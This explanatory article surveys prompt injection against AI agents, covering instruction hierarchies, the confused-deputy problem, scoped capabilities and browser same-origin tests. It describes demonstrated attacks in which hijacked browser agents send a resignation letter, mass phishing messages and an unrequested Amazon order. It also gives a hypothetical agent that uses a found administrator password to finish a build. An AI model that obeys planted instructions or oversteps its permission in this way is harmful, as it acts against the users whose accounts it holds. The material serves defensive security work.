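# Prompt injection and destructive actions by AI agents: browser tasks, API calls, package scripts and scoped permissions

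## How an agent comes to follow a stranger's instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads, and the model carries them out against the wishes of its user or operator. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test case in which a user asked the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on the reply, the agent read an email that an attacker had planted in the inbox, with instructions to resign on the user's behalf. The agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

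Nobody lost a job, because the attacker was a model that OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses in its own product. OpenAI then retrained the agent against this class of attack and strengthened the safeguards around it. But the attack relied on ordinary features of the browser and email. Atlas lets the agent click and type in the browser as its user would, and anyone who knows an email address can send a message to it. OpenAI compares prompt injection to the scams that people fall for online, and thinks it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

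### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions which software then carries out. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, does the rest, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two fit together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Applied to the inbox, the loop runs like this:

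1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions from the operator (the company or developer that set the agent up), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
2. The model processes the context and responds with a tool call, which is a request for a named action with given arguments, such as opening the newest unread email.
3. The harness runs the call.
4. The harness adds the result, here the full text of the email, to the end of the context and sends everything back to the model.

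The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of calls before that happens.

So the model never accesses the mailbox directly. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model only "emits a structured request", and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) concludes that the harness is the natural place to control a coding agent's actions, because it carries them out. However thoroughly an attacker has misled the model, the resignation letter still has to pass through ordinary software that could block it.

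The context also keeps growing. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and earlier exchanges carry over when the user sends another message. An email the agent opened at step 3 is therefore still in the input at step 40, when the model is choosing arguments for an unrelated call. Codex eventually replaces a long history with a shorter version to save space, but that version may still contain instructions planted in the email.

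### One sequence of tokens

For the resignation to happen, the model had to treat a stranger's email as an order. Why can't it just check who wrote what?

Before a model can process its context, software converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The user's request and the email reach the model as one long sequence of tokens. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) describes the usual way developers separate the parts, with special tokens that distinguish system messages from the developer, messages from the user, the model's own earlier outputs, and the outputs of tools. But these markers are also tokens in the sequence, and they influence the model's next prediction alongside everything else. Nothing in this process prevents a sentence marked as tool output from working as a command.

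Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a carelessly built site pastes them into its own query, which the database then executes. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database engine can't interpret it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. He argues that a parameterised query enforces a distinction the database already makes, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers have to add any separation between instructions and data themselves.

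Training is the main method developers have tried for stopping models from following a stranger's instructions. Wallace and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, proposed teaching models to rank instructions by source. For web browsing, they had one model plant instructions in search results and rewarded it when it confused the target model. They then trained the target to answer as it would have without the planted text. The training made models much more robust, even to kinds of attack it hadn't included. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the company's current ranking as system, developer, user, then tool.

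*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the resulting ranking as "a preference, not a partition". Test results support this. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 Mini further training of this sort, the model's score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 83 to 95 percent, but its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on more than two thousand scenarios in which a lower-ranked instruction contradicted a higher-ranked one. The best configuration kept to the ranking 97.8 percent of the time and the worst 32.9 percent. On average, the models resisted a user who contradicted the system message in 84.6 percent of cases, but resisted text returned by a tool in only 69.6 percent.

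Many of the scenarios behind that last figure test something milder than a hijacked action, such as whether a planted line can change the language of the reply, so the figure isn't a rate of hijacked actions. McCauley and colleagues found that several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than these milder changes. They also tried adding a warning to the model's standing instructions to distrust what tools return. How much this helped depended on the model and on how the planted text arrived.

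*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the unevenness. To study how a model internally represents the source of a passage, the researchers wrapped identical text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the text was always the same, the classifier could only learn the effect of the marker. When they then gave the model text that sounded like a user but sat under the tool marker, the classifier mostly identified it as user text. Style had the same internal effect as the official label and tended to override it when the two disagreed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion measured lowest and 70 percent where it measured highest.

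Ye and colleagues suspect that models that do well on safety tests are largely recognising familiar attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. This is harder to establish than the confusion itself, and the researchers could only examine models whose internals were open to them. Newer commercial agents do better than this account might suggest. In the browser tests described in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8 percent of the time, and none succeeded once the company added screening outside the model. Even so, the model's own resistance is a strong tendency rather than a guarantee like that of a parameterised query, which prevents a database from treating the values it is given as commands.

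Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in outside text also has a drawback, because users sometimes want those instructions followed. A user who asks an agent to set up a project according to its README file wants the agent to do what the README says. Wallace and colleagues warned early on that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be much worse at its job. The model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, which depends on what the instruction means, and it can judge wrongly.

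### Direct and indirect injection

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Attacks at that time were normally direct prompt injection, in which the user of an application types instructions that subvert it, perhaps to get around the developer's restrictions or to make it reveal its hidden system message.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks by someone other than the user. The attacker places instructions in material that the application is likely to retrieve, then waits for a user's request to bring them in. Among other systems, the researchers tested the Bing chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. They found that text on the page could steer the model even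 when the user couldn't see it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application.

Who wrote the text matters more than which input it came through. Greshake and colleagues count it as prompt injection when a user copies a passage from a website and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing that it contains instructions. The user is the victim in this case, even though the instructions arrive in the user's own message.

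The result that matters for an agent is its action, which *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) treats as a tool paired with its arguments. An attacker can target either one. The agent may call a tool unrelated to the request, for example by sending an email when the user asked for a summary of one. Or it may call the right tool with the wrong arguments, for example by deleting something in the system directory when the user asked it to delete a temporary folder. Wrong arguments are probably harder to catch, because at first glance the agent seems to be doing what the user asked.

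### The trust boundary

Because a model can't be relied on to track who wrote each part of its context, whoever builds or runs an agent has to decide outside the model which parts to trust, based on who could have written them. For a coding session, Bouras and colleagues trust the user's request, the developer's system prompt, and the user's private settings. They distrust everything that comes from the repository or from running a command, including source files and their comments, documentation, configuration files that any contributor can edit, and program output.

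Command output can carry a stranger's instructions, even though it appears on the user's own machine and may come from a command the user asked for. A test suite, for example, prints whatever its tests tell it to print, and a stranger may have written some of those tests. Some repositories also contain an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, that the harness loads automatically to guide the agent. Bouras and colleagues classify this file as untrusted, even though its purpose is to give instructions, because the repository controls it.

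An agent working in a browser or an inbox encounters more untrusted content. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. A message from a colleague should also be treated as untrusted, even if the colleague is trustworthy, because they aren't the person whose account the agent is using and somebody else may have written the document they forwarded.

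Tool descriptions are harder to classify as trusted or untrusted. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) classes them as trusted, along with the system prompt and the operator's policies. That is reasonable when the operator wrote the descriptions. But many agents also get tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and Bolin mentions that such a server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. A description that an outsider can rewrite should count as untrusted, however it is labeled in the harness.

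The model's own output is also untrusted, because the model has processed trusted and untrusted text together and either may have influenced a tool call. Bouras and colleagues therefore treat every tool call as an untrusted request.

### What injection is not

People use "prompt injection" loosely for almost any harm an agent does. The same damage can have four other causes, which call for different remedies.

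Sometimes the user is the one misusing the agent. Wallace and colleagues imagine a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's sales bot into selling a car for a dollar. This is a direct injection in which the user is the attacker and the operator is the victim. In an indirect injection, as Gong and Deng stress, the user's request remains innocent throughout.

Then there is plain error. Take the temporary folder again, and suppose that nobody planted anything: the model simply gets the path wrong and deletes the system files. The loss is identical. To tell the two apart an investigator has to look at what the agent had read, and Kim and colleagues offer a way of doing this with numbers. They remove one piece of the context at a time and measure how much less likely the action becomes:

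influence of X on action Y = log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X)

If the agent is working properly, the user's request has the most influence on an action such as sending or deleting. In a successful injection, the request's influence drops sharply, often to about zero, while that of one untrusted passage rises sharply. When an agent simply makes a mistake, the request may also lose influence, but no single outside passage becomes dominant. The contrast is presumably weaker where an attacker has changed only an argument, since the user did ask for that kind of action. Outside text can also cause bad behaviour without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention early incidents in which retrieved material accidentally provoked hostility from a chatbot.

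Unlike an error, overstepping serves the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing build. The agent lacks a permission it needs, so it uses an administrator's password it finds in a file, and the build works. The agent may have understood its instructions, but it did something the user never allowed. A filter that looks for planted instructions would not catch this, because no stranger was involved.

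Finally, an agent can run ordinary malware without any prompt injection. Bouras and colleagues point out that pytest, a common program for testing Python code, imports the project's own modules when it runs. If one of those modules is malicious, an agent that runs the tests at its user's request also runs the attacker's code. The same thing would happen if a person typed the command.

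## The authority an agent borrows from its user

The agent in OpenAI's resignation test could have done very little harm without its email tools. The model might still have followed the planted message and written a resignation letter, but the letter would only have appeared in the user's chat window. The letter reached the chief executive because the harness could send mail from the user's account, and a mail server accepts any message from a valid account.

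A program that can only write text can still cause harm. People believe false summaries, and Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that loading an image or offering a link to click can pass stolen information to an attacker. But text takes effect only when a person or another program acts on it. An agent's harness routinely acts on the model's tool calls.

This is dangerous because of ambient authority, which is power that applies to every request a program makes, so that naming a resource is enough to act on it. Bouras and colleagues describe a coding agent's harness as having the user's privileges while the model chooses the names on which those privileges act. Most ordinary software has the same excess of power. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, gives the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps save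 a game. On common operating systems of the time, it could also read the player's email. That risk is tolerable in a card game from an honest publisher because the game doesn't look for instructions in the email, as an agent might.

### The compiler and the billing file

The standard account of what goes wrong, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), predates language models. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file where it would write debugging output.

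Tymshare also wanted to know which language features people used, so its programmers had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, which was in SYSX too. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

Tymshare also kept its billing information in that directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the file because the compiler had its license. Tymshare lost the billing information. The user's own permissions didn't cover BILL, but the compiler was using the permission Tymshare had granted it for collecting statistics.

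Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone leads into using its own legitimate power on behalf of a person who lacks that power. The parts of his story correspond closely to those of a hijacked agent:

| Hardy's story | A hijacked agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and its harness |
| The home files license | The user's accounts and credentials |
| The user who supplied the name BILL | The stranger who planted the text |
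| The file name | The arguments of a tool call, and often the choice of tool |
| The operating system, checking the compiler's license | The mail server or shop, checking the user's account |
| The billing file | Anything the account can change or spend |

A hijacked agent is a worse case than Hardy's compiler in two ways. The person who ran the compiler caused the damage, whereas the person who runs a hijacked agent suffers it, and the culprit may never touch the agent. The compiler's user could also choose only where its debugging output went, while planted text can lead an agent to take a different action altogether.

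Hardy insists that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the license. The same thing can happen to an agent that summarises email. If its developer adds a tool for sending replies, the part that reads messages can become dangerous even though its code hasn't changed.

The obvious fixes didn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to ask for that. It also couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, since some people had legitimate access there, and a ban on the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, its own or its user's. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would now fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and files weren't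 the only things that needed protection.

That last repair would be even harder for an agent. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging, so it could at least have declared which job it was doing. A language model would have to identify whose instruction it was following, and Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion suggest that models do this unreliably.

### Capabilities, least privilege and complete mediation

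Hardy's preferred solution was to use capabilities instead of names. A capability both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging file. A user with no right to change BILL would have no capability for it to hand over, and knowing the file's name would not help.

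A scoped capability lets an agent's tool have one kind of effect on a stated set of resources. It adapts an idea from a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, which Miller and Shapiro treat as the original capability model. In that paper, each computation has a list of capabilities, and each capability points to an object and indicates what the computation can do with it. For example, a capability might let a program read a segment of memory but not write to it.

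Access control lists, the more common arrangement, record beside each resource who may use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that such lists always separate naming a resource from having the right to use it. The compiler's error came from this separation, since the user named the resource but the right to use it came from Tymshare's license.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protection, two of which bear directly on agents. Least privilege requires every program and user to have only the privileges needed for the job. They value it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It does this even if nobody knows why a program misbehaved. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies the principle to an email agent asked to summarise a message. The agent doesn't need tools for sending,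 forwarding or deleting mail. If it can see them while it reads an attacker's email, the defence depends entirely on the model refusing to misuse them.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. They add that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which agents make difficult. A mail server may correctly establish, for every message, that the request came from the user's account, but this doesn't reveal whether the user or a stranger's email prompted it. More frequent checks don't help if they verify only the account. Each check has to compare the request with something narrower, such as what the current task allows.

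### Permission, authority and blast radius

A list of an agent's permissions can badly understate the effects the agent could cause. Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do to objects it can access directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and sends copies of the text to Bob, who doesn't have that permission. Bob therefore has authority to read the file through Alice.

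Through prompt injection, a stranger whose only permission is to email a user can gain authority over the user's account. This happens if the user's agent reads the email and follows the instructions in it. The agent can also have more authority than its tools suggest. For example, if it may only edit files in one folder, but another program automatically runs whatever is in that folder, the agent has authority to run code even though it has no tool for doing so.

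An agent's blast radius is everything it could change or spend with its permissions if it were hijacked, and it makes sense to include indirect effects. A cautious estimate is based only on which programs have permission to reach which others, and assumes that each does the worst its permissions allow. A more precise estimate also considers how the programs behave, so it can rule out some effects. Miller and Shapiro think security research relied too heavily on the cautious method, because it doesn't account for programs whose purpose is to restrict others. For an agent, it is probably sensible to combine the two methods by assuming the worst of the model, whose behaviour an attacker may control, while taking into account the limits in the harness, which is ordinary code that a developer can inspect.

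The damage an attack can do also depends on how programs get access to files and other resources. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands for copying a file. The command `cp` receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. With `cat`, the shell that runs the command can open the two files first and pass along only those. On ordinary systems both commands run with all the user's authority, but only `cp` needs it. An agent's file tool usually works like `cp`, except that the file names come from a model that may have just read instructions from someone other than the user.

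### What counts as a destructive action

An agent's action is destructive if it changes, spends or sends something outside the agent's own session and the user hasn't authorised that effect. Authorisation covers what the user asked for and the steps the request plainly requires. The cause doesn't matter, so a mistaken deletion counts as much as one an attacker arranged.

This definition concerns loss of integrity, which is different from loss of confidentiality. Saltzer and Schroeder separate the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification, and note that someone can modify information without seeing it. Leaking a document is a confidentiality loss, while deleting it is an integrity loss, as is sending a false message in the user's name, even one that reveals nothing. An agent that forwards a confidential contract to a stranger causes both kinds of harm. Saltzer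 and Schroeder's third category is denial of use, where an intruder keeps the rightful user from the information. An agent could cause this by changing a password.

Destructive actions also differ in whether the user can undo them. An action is reversible if the user can restore the earlier state alone, without expense or other loss, before any person or program has acted on the change. By that standard, a sent email is irreversible once someone reads it.

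Iyer and Babu sort tools along similar lines. They rate a tool low-risk if it only reads or affects the agent's working state, medium-risk if it changes the user's things reversibly or with a small blast radius, and high-risk if its effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, or if it transfers something of value. They then give each tool the agent can see 0, 1 or 4 points according to its tier and add up the points, so one high-risk tool outweighs two medium-risk ones. The total is a rough guide to blast radius, but it doesn't reflect limits on a tool, so a payment tool capped at $20 scores the same as one with no cap.

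A few borderline cases show how the definition works.

Creating a draft email that the user didn't request counts as destructive because it changes the mailbox. The word sounds too strong, since the user can reverse the change by deleting the draft, as long as no one has sent it. Iyer and Babu's two annotators disagreed about whether creating a draft was low or medium risk, and settled such disputes by choosing the higher rating.

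When an agent commits to a side branch, it records changes to a project's files but keeps them apart from the main version. If the user asked only for an explanation of the code, the commit is destructive but reversible, because the user can delete the branch. However, many projects automatically run the code on every new branch, and deleting the branch won't undo what that code did.

An unrequested purchase is destructive even if the seller promises refunds. It isn't reversible in the sense above, because the user has to notice the charge in time and then depend on the seller to return the money. Iyer and Babu's high-risk tier covers transfers of value and makes no exception for refunds.

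If a user asks an agent to read a message, marking it as read is an ordinary part of the job and isn't destructive. If the user didn't ask, it is destructive, even though a single click reverses it. The user has to know that there is something to reverse, and the unread mark was how they would have noticed the message. If it was a payment reminder, the deadline may pass before they find it.

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their ratings treat each tool in isolation, although tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous in sequence. For example, creating a draft is a minor change unless another tool sends every draft in the folder.

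### Two rules for dangerous combinations

Developers can use two popular rules to quickly recognise a dangerous agent before anyone attacks it. Both count the agent's powers. Willison published the first, the "lethal trifecta", in June 2025. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, encounters untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid combining all three. He mentions a tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub with all three: it could read public issues that anyone might have written, access private repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

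The trifecta addresses data theft, but many destructive actions don't involve theft. An agent that sorts incoming mail might be able to delete messages but not send anything or load a web address. It lacks the third element, yet a planted email could still lead it to empty the inbox. An agent that maintains a public code project may have no private data to steal, but it could accept a stranger's harmful change into the code. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta leaves out some risks, including "even nastier" ones.

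Even when an agent has all three elements, a fix aimed at data theft may still allow destructive actions. Willison observes that companies usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. Suppose a company did this by letting its agent email only colleagues. Outsiders would no longer receive stolen files, but the resignation letter would still reach the chief executive, who is a colleague.

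Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) goes further. It lists three properties and allows an agent no more than two of them within a session, unless a person approves its actions or some other reliable check takes their place:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Willison welcomed the rule because the words "change state" cover deletions, purchases and edits to code. But he soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B could write and communicate freely, but only where nothing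 important was at stake, such as inside a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule, but it also makes B and C overlap. An agent that can change something important has access to a sensitive system, so it has both properties. For destructive actions, the Rule of Two therefore reduces to a simpler and stricter rule that an agent that reads strangers' text shouldn't be able to change anything important without approval. The rule's effect then depends on what the developer considers sensitive. A public code project contains no secrets, but if thousands of people install its code, it surely belongs under B.

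Meta's worked example is still about theft. An imaginary Email-Bot receives a spam message with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox to an attacker. Among other remedies, Meta suggests limiting new emails to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Limiting recipients would stop the forwarding but would again let the resignation letter through. A human check would stop both if the person read the draft, but Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly.

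The rule applies only within a single session, which raises another problem. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the security blogger mbgsec asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, and supposes that Meta meant only outside effects. mbgsec thinks internal changes would be crucial for an agent that keeps notes between sessions. A planted instruction saved in those notes could return in a later session, when the agent is no longer reading anything from strangers and its developer has allowed it both B and C. An unauthorised note of this kind counts as a destructive action under the definition above, because it changes something outside the session in which the agent wrote it.

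## Browser tasks: purchases and messages from logged-in accounts

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as coming from the user until they log out or the cookie expires. Many people have several of these logged-in sessions open at once, for email, shopping, messaging and perhaps a bank. An agent working in their browser can often use all of them, in which case its ambient authority covers every site where the user is still logged in.

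### The same-origin policy

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, which a University of Washington news release dates to 1995. The policy stops a script on one site from reading or changing a page from another, so a malicious page in one tab can't read the balance on a bank's page in the next tab or fill in the payment form there. It also applies within a tab. Ads often appear in frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, and the browser prevents an ad in a frame from reading the email displayed around it.

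An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. Pages on the same shop's website normally share an origin, but the http and https versions of a page have different origins.

The same-origin policy compares the origin of a script with the origin of the data it tries to access. It doesn't restrict users, who can read an order number in one tab and type it into another. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count this as an authorised transfer because the user knows about it. An agent can make the same transfer without the user knowing. What it reads in the first tab stays in its context, and the browser handles its typing and clicking in the second tab much as it would handle the user's. The policy's check doesn't apply to the agent because the agent isn't a script belonging to either page.

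An agent can carry an instruction from one browser tab to another, just as it can carry an order number. For example, it can read an instruction about the user's messaging account on a stranger's page, then follow it in the tab where that account is open.

This resembles cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the browser attaches the visitor's cookie. The browser is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The same-origin policy alone doesn't prevent this, because it mainly limits what a page can read from another site and still lets the page send many kinds of request there. Websites therefore put a secret token in their forms and reject submissions that lack it. A malicious page can't read the form, so it can't copy the token.

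This defence doesn't stop an agent that follows a planted instruction, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it with the genuine token, just as the user would. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, draws the comparison and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

That wouldn't stop attacks that stay within one site. Trail of Bits also stole information from an Instagram account by sending the account a direct message, which the agent read when the user asked for a summary. The agent could have sent the stolen information out through Instagram's own chat. In OpenAI's resignation test, the planted email arrived in the same mailbox the agent used to send the resignation letter, so even a perfect same-origin policy for agents would have allowed the attack.

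### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington examined what happens to the same-origin policy if an injection succeeds. They tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in late January and early February 2026. They made simple web pages on two domains, each listing different animals that a fictional Alice likes. One page might mention cats and contain a frame from the other domain that mentioned horses. If the agent answered a question about the outer page with "horses", it had read across the boundary between the two domains.

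The researchers also checked whether the agents could type into a page and whether they would follow a page's instructions. In the second test, the user asked the agent to take any actions specified on the page, and the instructions there were to fill in two text boxes.

| Browser | Read a frame from another origin | Typed into a page at the user's request | Obeyed the test page |
|---|---|---|---|
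| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

A "yes" means that the agent did it at least once, so the table doesn't show how often it happened. A "no" doesn't prove that the agent was unable to do it, because the researchers usually couldn't tell whether it had just declined, and a model that declines once may comply with a better-written request. Atlas without Agent Mode, for instance, didn't read frames in the official tests but had sometimes done so in earlier ones.

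The researchers demonstrated a complete data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, where the agent carried text from a page on another origin to one of their test pages. They showed this both with an outer page taking text from a frame and with a frame taking text from the outer page. The second case is probably more dangerous on real websites, because many sensitive sites block other sites from framing them but plenty of them display ads in frames.

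Roesner and Kohlbrenner found only the preconditions for an attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. These agents could read content from another origin and type into a page, so a successful injection could have combined the two. The researchers had no injection that worked on these agents, but they didn't try hard to find one because they were studying what the rest of the browser would do after an injection succeeded.

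They also describe a forged action, in which a page from one origin gets the agent to submit a form on another. Forged actions matter more than data theft for purchases and messages, but there is less evidence for them. They considered the attack possible on the same four browsers if an injection succeeded, and demonstrated part of it on Claude for Chrome. An instruction in a frame led Claude to add a line of text to the surrounding page, but only after the user had confirmed the action. Claude for Chrome is an extension with access to every site, and it was the only agent they found that could run its own JavaScript inside a page, so a successful injection there could do more than click and type.

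They conclude that in these browsers the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. The Atlas result supports this by showing that the boundary fails once the agent obeys planted text. However, the text in that demonstration was simplified, and the result does not show how often an agent would obey.

### SOPBench

Wang and colleagues measured how often a planted instruction leads a browser agent to copy private information from one page to another. Their benchmark, SOPBench, has ten kinds of page with private information, including email, banking and pharmacy pages, and five kinds where a leak would matter, which imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first did a task that involved the user's private information. It then did a harmless task on a second page, where the researchers had planted an instruction to copy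 the information onto that page. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data specified in the instruction.

The researchers ran the three open-source browsers 100 times on each of the 50 combinations. Someone had to operate Atlas and Comet by hand, so they got three runs per combination. That is too few to say much about any single combination, so the totals are more informative. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, copied the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

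Leak rates varied widely by type of page. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on the imitation Google Forms but in 12 of 30 on GitHub. Some of the gap may be because an attacker controls the whole page in a form but can only post an issue or a comment on GitHub. With GPT-5.4, the open-source browser BrowserOS had leak rates from 3 percent on one Reddit combination to 100 percent on most of the forms. These attacks were handwritten, and the rates generally rose when the researchers used a second model to refine the planted text against the open-source browsers.

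Some leaks happened without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the page into a text box, it copied the frame's contents every time. A user might well want the frame in the summary, but nobody had authorised that transfer. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited two ordinary pages in turn, with no planted instructions. The high leak rates in the main test therefore came from the planted instructions rather than from a general tendency to mix up sites.

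SOPBench provides little evidence about unwanted purchases or messages to third parties. *SPIDES* (2026), which compares security tests for browser agents, lists it as covering attacks on confidentiality but not on integrity. The two kinds of attack overlap, since an agent that copies a booking reference into a Reddit comment has also posted something its user didn't ask for. But SOPBench doesn't test whether an agent would buy something, and models might resist that more firmly.

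Wang and colleagues also built a defence called SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin, and passes the labels on to anything the agent writes from that material. If the agent is about to enter text into a page from a different origin, SOPGuard stops it and asks the user. This reduced violations on the benchmark to zero with no measurable loss in completed tasks, and increased running time by 2 to 6 percent.

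However, the labels depend partly on the model. SOPGuard uses it to identify which earlier material each new piece of text came from, because labelling every sentence with every site visited would cause constant false alarms. The two stronger models' labels had an average overlap of at least 0.955 with those of human annotators, where 1 is perfect. SOPGuard also runs its check only when the agent enters text, so a click on a "buy" or "delete" button would probably pass.

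### PleaseFix: messages and an unrequested order

The clearest evidence about unwanted actions comes from Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. In August 2026 its researchers presented a group of attacks they call PleaseFix at Black Hat USA, a security conference. They demonstrated attacks on Atlas, Claude in Chrome (the extension in the Washington tests), Gemini in Chrome, Comet and Copilot in Edge.

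Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on Atlas. In both, a user asked the agent to do something ordinary with a post on X, such as signing up for a newsletter. The agent read a comment that the researchers had planted under the post, which led it to a page they controlled. In the first attack, the agent opened WhatsApp's website, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent every contact a phishing message from the user's account. In the second, it went to Amazon, put goods in the user's basket and changed the delivery address to the researchers' own. The order then went through on the user's card.

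Neither action had anything to do with a newsletter. Both were destructive, and the user couldn't count on undoing either.

Zenity's researchers considered Atlas the most heavily protected of the browsers they tested. Most of its protections depended on a model's judgment of whether a page looked malicious or whether the user wanted an action. The researchers bypassed all of these, including the rule that the agent must ask before sending a message, which was only an instruction in its system prompt.

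Ordinary code, by contrast, enforced the limit on purchases by preventing the agent from completing an order. The researchers never broke this restriction, but it blocked one route to a purchase and left open another with the same effect. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent lacked permission to place the order but still had the authority to get it placed.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports other unwanted changes in logged-in accounts. When a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarize their inbox, it read a malicious email and then shared the user's entire Google Drive with the attacker. This worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. After reading false entries planted in the browser's history, Gemini deleted running servers from an Amazon cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository. Strangers can influence browser history, so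 it belongs with the untrusted input, even though a user would naturally think of it as their own record.

All of these were researchers' demonstrations, not thefts from the public. Even so, a machine-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*, classifies the WhatsApp messages as harm that has already occurred, while also calling the attack a proof of concept. Zenity, which has a commercial interest in the problem, published its demonstrations without success rates. They show that the attacks could work, but not how likely an attack would be on an ordinary day.

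### How the vendors responded

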